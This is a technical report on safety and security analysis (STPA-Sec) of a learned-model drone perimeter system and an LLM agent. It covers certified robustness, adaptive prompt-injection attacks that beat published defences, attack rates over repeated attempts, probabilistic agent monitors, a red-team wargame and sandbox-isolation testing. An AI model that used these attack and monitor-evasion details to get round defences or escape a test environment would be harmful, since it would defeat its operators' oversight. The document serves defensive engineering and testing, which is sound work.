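Bound propagation struggles with large networks. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every brightness value in each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common answer.

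Suppose the leading answer has a probability of at least *p_A* under this noise, and every other answer at most *p_B*. Then the smoothed answer can't change for any alteration of total size below

*R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))*.

Here *Φ⁻¹* is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Total size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With *σ* = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.99 and *p_B* = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16.

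Software has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the team chooses. Sampling is also slow. At a millisecond per noisy copy, 100,000 copies take 100 seconds for one image, which is long enough for an intruder to get out of sight.

A radius of 1.16 permits only a small change. Spread evenly over the 150,528 brightness values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, it amounts to less than one brightness step per value. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that alters each of its 7,500 values by 0.5 has a total size of 43, about 37 times the radius. If 99% of the noisy copies of the patched image are classified as "no person", the formula certifies that wrong answer with the same radius.

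### Proofs for patches, and why they stop at a disguise

A patch changes a few pixels a lot, so a guarantee against it has to limit the area of the change, not its strength. Levine and Feizi, who devised the partition vote for poisoned data, published such a guarantee for image classifiers in 2020. Their classifier labels one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time, and the most common label wins. If strips 20 pixels wide start at each of 224 columns, a patch 30 pixels wide can touch only 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 of them. Suppose the classifier labels 180 strips "person" and 44 "nothing". Even if the patch changes 49 of the "person" labels to "nothing", "person" still wins by 131 to 93.

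This comes closest to proving that "the vision model shall not be fooled by patches", but it assumes the patch is at most 30 pixels wide. An intruder can exceed that width by wearing a patterned poncho or moving closer to the camera. A classifier given only strips of each image also makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

These guarantees don't cover disguises. Wearing a friendly uniform changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, but a larger radius wouldn't help. The vision model correctly labels the intruder a "person", but the system misjudges which side that person is on. An image of a friendly soldier may differ from one of a disguised intruder only in a face or a badge, and a model whose radius covered that difference would have to give both the same label.

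Researchers can replace pixel distance with a more meaningful kind of change. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the proof covers every version it can generate within a set range. Six tools settled all 72 problems. Applying this approach to uniforms would require a generator that could draw every uniform an intruder might wear, and evidence that it could.

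Even simple physical changes are hard to cover. The camera-motion benchmark covers movements of about 0.01 millimetres and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, whereas a hovering drone drifts by centimetres.

### Reachability of small control loops

Proofs are better suited to networks that receive a few physical quantities instead of an image. The analyst can then ask which states the whole control loop can reach after each step, starting from any state in a given set.

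Suppose a learned controller slows a drone as it nears a fence. The drone starts 30 to 31 metres away at 4 to 5 m/s. Bound propagation shows that, for every state in this set, the network brakes at between 1 and 2 m/s². After one second:

- the speed lies between 4 − 2 = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4 m/s
- the distance lies between 30 − 4.5 = 25.5 and 31 − 3 = 28 metres

The software repeats the calculation from this new set. If no set ever touches the fence, the controller provably stops in time from every starting state. But the sets grow, and the range of distances has already widened from 1 metre to 2.5. This is partly because the calculation combines any speed in the set with any braking between 1 and 2 m/s², although the network picks a single braking value for each state. After enough steps, the sets may be too loose to prove that the controller stops in time.

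Much of the research therefore looks for tighter shapes. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) applies one such shape, the hybrid zonotope, to an inverted pendulum under a neural controller and overlays sample trajectories on the computed reachable sets.

ARCH-COMP, another yearly comparison of verification tools, has a category for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in 2026. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a new tool, CLIPPER, on the 2025 suite, which has 12 problems over nine systems. The largest systems include an airplane with 12 state variables and an attitude controller with six. CLIPPER solved both, while CORA, an established tool, solved neither. A few of the suite's specifications turned out to be false.

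CLIPPER's analysis works in discrete time, so its proofs cover the state only at each tick. A drone flying at 10 m/s with ten ticks a second moves a metre between ticks, and the fence margin has to include that metre. The model of the vehicle matters as much. The quadrotor benchmark in VNN-COMP models the vehicle's motion with a small network that its designers trained to imitate a quadrotor in two dimensions, so the proof applies to that network rather than to a real quadrotor.

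This suggests that if the team wants a learned controller for flying, it should feed the controller position, speed and heading and keep camera images out of that loop. A proof then has a realistic chance of succeeding.

### Why nobody has proved the agent's requirement

Proving that the agent ignores instructions in retrieved text first requires defining which strings are instructions. Databases had the same problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Narisetty and colleagues point out that parameterised queries solved it by fixing the structure of the command before the user's input arrives. This works because a database language has a grammar that separates code from data, which ordinary language lacks, and a model follows instructions wherever they appear.

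The sentence filter in the VNN-COMP table shows how small the provable cases are. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units classifies the list. The filter might recognise a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. The property requires the right label for every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases. Although the designers had trained the filter against attacks, the property failed for 662 of 1,080 boxes. Some of those failures may occur at points that match no real sentence. The proofs cover only the filter, not the language model that produced the numbers or what an agent does next.

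### Training-based defences under adaptive attack

Model developers therefore train their models to resist planted instructions, or add filters that look for them, and test the result. For years, the tests used fixed lists of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues collect what happened when researchers designed attacks for the particular defence:

| Defence | What the adaptive attack achieved |
|---|---|
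| StruQ, which fine-tunes the model | Success of 0.80 to 1.00 on one benchmark and about 1.00 on another, where 1 means every attack works |
| SecAlign, a later fine-tuning method | 0.46 and 0.88 on the same two benchmarks |
| Attention Tracker, a detector | It missed every attack, after a perfect score on standard tests |
| Twelve published defences | Over 90% success against most of them |

The last row comes from work by Nasr and colleagues in October 2025. Most of the twelve defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but human attackers reached 100%.

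The twelve defences include filters and prompting tricks as well as training, so the result is not specific to training. Some of them do hold ordinary attacks to low success rates, but a low rate against a fixed list of attacks did not imply a low rate against an attacker who adapts. The status "measured" therefore means little without a statement of what the attacker was allowed to do.

### Repeated attempts

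The number of attempts is the easiest part of that statement to forget. Anthropic published a useful set of figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025 that it has since superseded. An adaptive attack tool planted instructions in coding environments. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

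The table compares this with the measured figures, as Narisetty and colleagues quote them.

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The attempts are not independent. Among targets that survived the first attempt, each of the next nine succeeded about 3.9% of the time on average. Among those that survived ten, the rate fell to about 0.65% per attempt, probably because targets differ in difficulty and the early attempts had already succeeded against the easier ones.

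The risk still nearly doubles between ten and 100 attempts, and the figures don't show where it stops rising. If the rate stayed at 0.65% per attempt, attacks would succeed against almost every target within 1,000 attempts. If the remaining targets resist further attempts, the total would stay near 63%. A team can find out only by running the longer test on the model version it uses.

An attacker can often make many attempts with little effort. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and someone who captures a drone can extract the vision model's weights and try millions of patches on a computer before approaching the fence.

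### Writing a measured constraint

The analyst makes the constraint measurable by replacing "shall not be fooled" with a rate that a test could disprove. The results in this illustration are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Entry | Vision model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | Printed patches up to 40 cm wide; testers have the weights and 10,000 search steps per patch | 100 attempts per target; testers know the prompt and the defences |
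| Failure | The model reports no person during a walk across the strip | The agent issues a command that the planted text asked for |
| Trials | 60 patches, one walk each | 300 targets |
| Failures | 12 (20%) | 3 (1%) |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 30% | 2.6% |
| Expires | After six months, or with new weights or a new camera | After three months, or with a new model version or tool |
| On expiry | Guards patrol the strip | The operator confirms every mission |

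The upper limit comes from a standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson bound. For *k* failures in *N* trials it is

*u = F⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, N − k)*,

where *F⁻¹* is the inverse cumulative function of the beta distribution and *α* is 0.05 for 95% confidence. In words, if the true failure rate were *u*, a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. No finite test gets the limit down to zero. With no failures in 300 trials, it is still 1.0%.

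Each trial has to be one target with its full budget of attempts, because attempts on the same target are related. The agent's test therefore has an *N* of 300, even though it involves up to 30,000 attempts. Counting each attempt as a trial would make the interval far narrower than the evidence supports.

The interval accounts for chance in the choice of targets but not for improvements in attack methods, so the constraint needs an expiry date even if nobody changes the model. A published attack that beats the budget should end the constraint early.

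### Combining unreliable checks

Once several checks have measured failure rates, the analyst will want a figure for the whole chain. Multiplying the rates assumes independence, which is usually wrong. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute the worst case over every possible correlation instead. Two rules do most of the work:

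- The chance that A and B both happen is at most the smaller of the two chances.
- The chance that A or B happens is at most their sum.

In their example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with another and emails the result to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. Without assuming independence, the redacted file is still sensitive with probability at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1, so the merged file is sensitive with probability at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Assuming independence gives 0.272. A monitor that blocks at 0.3 would stop the email if it used the upper bound and allow it if it assumed independence.

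The gap can be much larger. If a redaction tool has a 10% failure rate, running it twice leaves the bound at 10%, rather than the 1% that independent failures would give, because a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again.

The exact calculation doubles in size with each extra fact, so for long chains the paper uses a faster approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. The approximation took about a quarter of a second on average on two agent benchmarks. On one of them, with a risk limit of 20%, it caught every run whose exact worst case exceeded the limit, while a simulation that assumed independence caught 60% of them. The experiment used randomly generated failure probabilities and only small tasks, so it tests the calculation but not whether a real monitor catches leaks.

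The method is of limited use against attackers because it assumes they can't change the failure rates, and adaptive attacks change them. If a redaction tool fails on 1% of ordinary documents, that rate doesn't apply to a document an attacker wrote. On long runs, the bound can also reach 100%, for example after merging twenty files with a 5% risk each, and the monitor then blocks everything.

By the same rules, an earlier calculation about the drones needs correcting. The vision model missed 10% of people in ordinary clothes and the thermal sensor missed 5%, and multiplying these rates gave a 0.5% chance that both would miss the same person. Without evidence that the misses are independent, the team can justify only 5%, the rate of the better sensor alone. A team can count a second unreliable check as lowering the failure rate only when it has shown that the two checks fail for different reasons.

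### One layer among several

A measured constraint on the network is still worth having because it reduces how often the outer defences are needed. If 1,000 planted emails arrive in a year and the model follows 4.7% of them, the tool policy has to block 47 harmful calls instead of 1,000. The model is also the only defence against some attacks, such as the planted review that steers a purchase the user asked for.

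Preventing a loss should not depend on such a constraint alone, however. Every drone in the swarm runs the same weights, so an adversarial patch that defeats one defeats them all, and adding a second drone gives no protection. The measured rate also covers only the testers' attacks, and an intruder may use different ones.

The analyst can check for this dependence by removing the measured constraint from the list and tracing the loss scenario again. In the patch scenario, the thermal sensor still raises the alert. In the disguise scenario, if the intruder has also copied a valid tag, no other constraint on the list stops the crossing, and a better vision model would not change that.

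## Testing the set of constraints and recording what remains open

Removing one constraint and retracing a scenario shows how much that scenario depends on it. The analyst also has to check the whole list, because constraints that each work alone can still leave a scenario uncovered, contradict each other or give an attacker something new to trigger. The checks run in this order:

1. Trace every constraint to a loss scenario, and through it to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss.
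2. Find the scenarios that no enforced constraint stops.
3. Look for constraints that a controller can't obey at the same time.
4. Test each enforcement point and the assumptions behind it.
5. Repeat the analysis on every controller that the constraints have added.

### Tracing in both directions

A constraint that doesn't trace to any loss scenario may be obsolete, or it may protect against an attack that nobody wrote down. The analyst should find out which before deleting it.

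OMG, the standards body behind the modelling language SysML, has an example that keeps these links in a software model of a car's headlamp. Each constraint links to a hazard, and each loss scenario links to an unsafe control action. One hazard is that the headlamp creates a hidden channel for sending out data. Its second-level constraint calls for "<detect, respond, recover>" measures, where the angle brackets mark a blank for the engineer to fill in. The trace is complete even though this constraint doesn't yet specify anything to build, so a full set of links is weak evidence that a system is secure.

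In the second check, the analyst writes down, for each scenario, the enforced constraint that stops it. The table lists these constraints for some of the scenarios behind UCA-05, the missing alert.

| Scenario | Enforced constraint that stops it | Candidate for closing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A decoy draws the drone off its route | The flight control system refuses detours that would take too long | – |
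| An intruder wears a friendly uniform without a tag | Anyone without a valid tag causes an alert | – |
| An intruder wears a friendly uniform with a copied tag | None | Electronic badges that answer a random number |
| An intruder wears an adversarial patch | A moving thermal return without a detection causes an alert | – |
| An intruder wears a patch and an insulating blanket | None | Buried vibration sensors |

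The third and fifth rows are cases that the constraint in the row above does not cover. If the analyst had left them as remarks under that constraint, every scenario in the table would have looked covered.

### The 2026 wargame

A trace covers only the scenarios on the list. A team can look for missing scenarios by asking a second team to attack the system, as Walsh and colleagues did in the exercise that supplied the drone example. Earlier research at their institute found that people who test generative AI by attacking it tend to focus on the model instead of the whole system, and seldom connect their attacks to real-world harm.

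The blue team knew the design. It worked through STPA-Sec and favoured mitigations that would help in many scenarios. The red team had only an outsider's knowledge and used a modified version:

1. It chose the losses and hazards that it wanted to cause.
2. It had no control structure, so it worked out what any such system would have to do. It arrived at five responsibilities: plan the mission, avoid obstacles and aircraft, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone stable and on its route, and recognise and remember anything worth reporting.
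3. It identified unsafe control actions for those responsibilities.
4. It designed attacks, preferring those that would work on many possible designs, and listed the reconnaissance that each one needed.

All five responsibilities existed in the blue team's system. An attacker can therefore do much of this analysis without stealing documents, and keeping the control structure secret gives little protection.

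The red team listed sensitive information and the mission first among the shared losses, while the blue team listed loss of life and equipment first. The blue team missed one hazard, the uncontrollable drone. This kind of omission is serious because the analyst derives unsafe control actions, scenarios and constraints from the hazards, so no later step would supply the ones that follow from a missing hazard.

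The red team came up with 21 attacks.

| Result | Attacks | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the system | 20 | 95% |
| Not anticipated by the blue team | 11 | 52% |
| At least partly successful | 10 | 48% |
| Unsuccessful | 11 | 52% |

Of the three attacks on UCA-05, the disguise failed against the AprilTags and the decoy succeeded. Walsh and colleagues concluded that only practical red teaming could determine whether the adversarial patch would work.

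These outcomes are judgements about a design, and nobody has tested them with a real drone or printed patch. The conclusion about the disguise depends on intruders not copying a tag, an assumption graded in this report as an aspiration. The conclusion about the decoy is firmer because it follows from the system's rule that a drone investigates ambiguous signatures.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables blue teams to anticipate attacks and develop mitigations. The totals alone can't show that anticipating an attack helped to stop it, because the 11 unanticipated attacks and the 10 that at least partly succeeded could overlap almost entirely or hardly at all. The exercise also had no comparison team working without STPA-Sec.

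They also conclude that the method directs red teams towards the whole system, and this conclusion has better support. Of the 20 attacks listed in the slides, about five target a learned model directly. The others include draining the battery, jamming the radio, spoofing the laser sensor with mirrors and flying the drone into wires less than a millimetre thick.

A team that runs its own exercise can use the overlap to estimate how many attacks both sides missed. If the blue team lists *B* attacks, the red team lists *R*, and *M* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

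*B × R / M*.

Suppose the blue team had listed 16 attacks, and 10 of them matched the red team's 21. The estimated total is then 16 × 21 / 10, or about 34. The two lists together contain 27, which leaves about seven that neither team found. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but both teams will tend to think of the obvious attacks, so the true number of missing attacks is probably higher.

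### A fail-safe as an attack path

One attack on the red team's list triggers the drones' fail-safes through sensor failures, exploiting the kind of defence that earlier sections recommended. The drone compares two position sources, treats a missing reading as a disagreement, and lands if it can't trust its position. An intruder who jams one source can therefore ground the drone and walk across the stretch it was watching.

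The fail-safe has to stay, because a drone with a false position may leave its permitted area or hit something. The analyst writes the unsafe control action, "the flight control system lands the drone before anything else can watch its stretch", and looks for limits on when drones may land and how many may land.

The time limit comes from the geofence calculation, in which a drone with 60 metres to spare and a position error growing by one metre per second had 60 seconds to act. The drone can keep watching its stretch for the first 40 seconds while it calls for cover, then use the last 20 to land.

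The limit on numbers comes from the 90-second limit on unobserved ground. If *n* drones normally pass every point each 40 seconds, and *k* of them land while the rest share the perimeter evenly, the new interval is 40*n*/(*n* − *k*). The constraint is

*40n/(n − k) ≤ 90*.

Six of the 12 drones can land, because the other six still pass each point every 80 seconds. If a seventh lands, the interval rises to 96 seconds. Even with only six on the ground, the remaining drones have no time for detours.

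These limits lead to three constraints, again as an illustration:

- A drone that loses its position source must alert the operator at once, keep watching for 40 seconds, and then land.
- When a seventh drone starts its fail-safe, the system must tell the guards which stretches to cover.
- No single transmitter may be able to ground more than six drones, so at least six need a position source that doesn't depend on the satellite signal.

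The alert doesn't have to establish whether weather or an intruder caused the failure, since the stretch needs watching in both cases.

Where a drone lands also matters. *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, by Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues, gives vehicles that lose communication a plan fixed in advance. An aircraft lands at a set recovery point, a surface vessel holds its position, and an underwater vehicle resurfaces. Operators can predict what the vehicles will do, but so can anyone waiting at the recovery point to capture the aircraft. The drones' recovery points should therefore be inside the base and in view of guards.

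### Conflicts between constraints

The fail-safe problem is also a conflict between safety and security. Safety requires the drone to land when its position is unreliable, but security requires it not to land while nothing else covers its stretch. A controller can't meet both requirements when these conditions occur together, which the attacker can bring about.

In *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis* (2017), Pereira, Hirata and colleagues proposed a way for software to find such pairs. Their method extends Thomas's format for safety constraints, which gives each constraint four parts. The table applies the method to the drone.

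| Part | Safety constraint | Security constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Flight control system | Flight control system |
| Type | Must | Must not |
| Action | Land the drone | Land the drone |
| Context | The position is unreliable | No other drone can cover the stretch in time |

The software flags a conflict when the actions match, the types are opposite and the contexts can be true together. Pereira and colleagues applied the scheme to a bank's revolving door with a built-in metal detector and a guard who has a remote control. The safety analysis produced 12 constraints and the security analysis produced 10. The scheme flagged a conflict between a constraint that the guard must unlock the door in an emergency, for example to let people escape a fire, and a constraint that the door system must never unlock it in an emergency.

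They say designers can either change the system or refine the constraints in space or time until both can hold. For the door, they refined the constraints in space, so that the guard unlocks only the exit lane. This led them to recommend two separate doors. The 40-second rule for the drone refines the constraints in time. It doesn't remove the conflict completely, because after 40 seconds the drone lands whether or not cover has arrived, leaving the guards to handle the remaining gap.

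Comparing every pair by hand soon becomes impractical. The door has 12 × 10 = 120 safety-security pairs, and a system with 200 constraints of each type has 40,000. Pereira and colleagues reported that manual comparison was practically unfeasible for an aircraft's flight management system. They work through only one conflict in their paper and don't measure how many the scheme would miss.

Some conflicts are hard to find by matching words. Under the door's safety list, the system must unlock in an emergency but must never unlock while an armed person is in the entrance lane. These conditions are worded differently, but both would be true if a fire broke out with an armed person in the lane. Actions with different names can also conflict. For example, a drone can't land and hold its position at the same time. The teams therefore need a shared vocabulary and a list of incompatible actions before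 they run the comparison.

The same comparison can reveal where one mechanism satisfies two constraints. For example, a rule that mission commands expire after 60 seconds protects against both a stuck controller and a forged command, so the team should build and test it once.

Engineers can use formal models to find conflicts that involve more than two constraints. Dghaym and colleagues used Event-B, a mathematical language for describing a system by its variables, the events that change them, and its invariants, the conditions that must always hold. For each event, the software generates a task to prove that the event preserves the invariants. If two invariants conflict, at least one proof fails, which alerts the engineer.

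Their system plans missions for a group of unmanned aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. One invariant required every mission in progress to have vehicles with the minimum capabilities. They couldn't prove it while allowing an operator to reassign a vehicle during a mission, so they weakened it to a condition for starting a mission. This is a sensible repair, but it no longer guarantees that a mission keeps those capabilities after it starts. A similar rule for the drones, "start only with at least six in the air", would not cover a jammer who arrives later.

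Dghaym and colleagues also modelled sending plans to a ground station with and without encryption. The invariants required a station to act only on plans meant for it and to know only those plans. One proof failed for unencrypted messages because an intruder could learn a plan. When messages were encrypted, an intruder could still intercept them but couldn't read them.

A policing function, separate from the planner, rejects any plan that crosses a no-go zone. Its proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so engineers can replace the planner, even with a learned one, and keep the proof.

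The method requires expertise in formal modelling. Dghaym and colleagues manually linked the analysis to the model and manually translated the model into Python, so a translation mistake could make the code violate a property proven for the model. They couldn't model one requirement, to process only messages that are expected and in the correct format, so they left it until implementation.

### Testing enforcement points

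The tests for an enforced constraint follow from the three criteria for a reference monitor, plus the requirement that it fails safely. The tester can replace the network with a program that sends the forbidden command directly, which is quicker than fooling the network.

| Property | Test on the drone system |
|---|---|
| Impossible to bypass | Send a forbidden mission command through the agent, the tool server, the maintenance link and any other path to the drone |
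| Impossible to alter | Using the agent's own account, try to change the limits, the software and the clock |
| Correct | Send commands just inside and just outside each limit, and several permitted commands that together exceed it |
| Fails safely | Stop the checker, fill its memory or cut its sensor, and see whether commands still go through |

Each test should also run once with the checker switched off. If the test still passes, something else blocked the command, or the command would never have worked, and the test provides no evidence about the checker.

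The tester then has to check the constraints together, because a drone might pass separate tests of its geofence, collision avoidance and low-battery landing but fail when all three apply at once.

### Testing assumptions

An enforced constraint holds only while its assumptions do, so each assumption needs a test that could show it to be false. "The test network is isolated" is a good example, because teams rely on it whenever they let an agent attempt something dangerous. A tester could proceed as follows:

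1. Define the claim, for instance that no program on the test network can exchange data with any machine outside it.
2. List the possible routes out: direct connections, name look-ups, package downloads, shared storage, and other machines on the same network.
3. From inside, with the same account and tools that the agent will have, try to reach a server outside that the team controls.
4. Check that server's log as well as the error message inside. A look-up can carry data out even if the reply never comes back.
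5. Open one route deliberately and confirm that the test detects it.
6. Repeat the test before every run and monitor the traffic during it, since a configuration change can open a route at any time.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test environments that staff believed had no internet access but did, and acknowledges that checking every access path beforehand would have helped reveal this sooner. The six steps still cover only the routes on the tester's list, and a capable agent may find another, so the monitoring has to continue during the run.

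Other assumptions need physical tests. To check the braking figure of 4 m/s², someone has to stop a drone in the strongest wind the team allows for flying. To check that two position sources fail separately, someone has to jam one and watch the other. A constraint should lose its "enforced" status as soon as one of its assumptions fails a test, even if the checker works perfectly.

### Repeating the analysis on new controllers

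The derivations have added several controllers to the drone system, including the coverage monitor, which tracks when a drone last saw each stretch. The fail-safe constraints give it another task, which is to send neighbours to cover for a grounded drone. The four types of unsafe control action then apply to the monitor:

- It doesn't send a neighbour, because forged position reports show the grounded drone still flying.
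- It sends a neighbour when no drone has landed, because an attacker has faked a fail-safe notice. This thins out the neighbour's own stretch.
- It sends the neighbour too late, because it waits for the 90 seconds to pass instead of acting on the fail-safe notice.
- It calls the neighbour back too soon, before the first drone has returned.

The first two constraints require authentication for both kinds of message. The third changes the monitor's trigger, and the fourth adds a condition to the end of the command.

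The repetition has to stop at some point, or each monitor would need another monitor. A practical rule is to stop when a pass changes only thresholds and conditions and adds no controller, command or feedback channel. The analyst records whatever is still uncovered as an open scenario.

### The record

Pereira and colleagues end their process with a "Security and Safety Dossier", which lists the constraints, the relationships between them, the measures chosen and the vulnerabilities. The analysts also state whether the measures address each constraint completely or partly. The record for a learned controller needs more detail, because a test result may no longer hold after the weights change. The template below has seven fields, and the three entries and their test results are invented for illustration.

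| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A drone without a reliable position watches its stretch for 40 seconds, then lands inside the base | The vision model reports a person wearing a printed patch up to 40 cm wide | The system raises an alert for an intruder with a friendly uniform and a copied tag |
| Status | Enforced | Measured: 12 misses in 60 walks, upper limit 30% | Aspiration |
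| Enforcement point | Flight control system | None; the thermal alert in the tool server is the backup | None |
| Assumption | The position error grows by at most 1 metre per second | Intruders' patches are no better than the testers' | Nobody copies the tag of a soldier on duty |
| Evidence | 100 simulated sensor failures and 10 in flight | Field test, valid for six months | None |
| Owner | Lead engineer for flight software | Head of testing | Commander of the base |
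| Review trigger | New sensor or wind limit; any real fail-safe landing | New weights or camera; a newly published attack | A lost tag; any intruder found with a tag |

The owner of an enforced constraint is whoever can repair the mechanism that enforces it. An aspiration has no such mechanism, so its owner should be someone with the authority to accept the risk, pay for a new sensor or post more guards. Otherwise, open entries tend to stay with an engineer who can't resolve them.

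### Article 15 and the STPA standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their defences must cover poisoned training data and pretrained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the Act does little to explain these attacks.

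The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, set new dates for these requirements. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. One reason the regulation gives for changing the Act is that the technical standards are late. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The record's review triggers are stricter, since a newly published attack can reopen an entry without any design change.

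The drone system would probably be exempt from the AI Act. As Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains, the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though national security can be hard to separate from public security in practice. A similar swarm guarding a civilian port might not qualify. Under the 2026 regulation, EU aviation rule-makers must also take the high-risk requirements into account for AI safety components.

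Article 15 is still a useful comparison for the record. It requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, which resembles a "measured" entry. But a provider could declare accuracy on ordinary images and leave out the miss rate under attack, which the record includes. The article also has no equivalent of the four statuses, so a filter that reduces attacks and a checker that blocks them could both count as appropriate measures.

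The article suggests redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, for robustness and discusses attackers in a separate paragraph. A team that worked through the paragraphs one at a time could add a landing rule for robustness and then fail to check it against attackers, even though a jammer can use that rule to clear the perimeter.

The headlamp example follows SAE J3307, a standard for STPA in all industries, and Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Each constraint in the example has an identifier, a text and links to hazards. A team that already keeps such a model can add a status, evidence, an owner and a review trigger to each constraint, so that the trace also shows which links end in a working mechanism.
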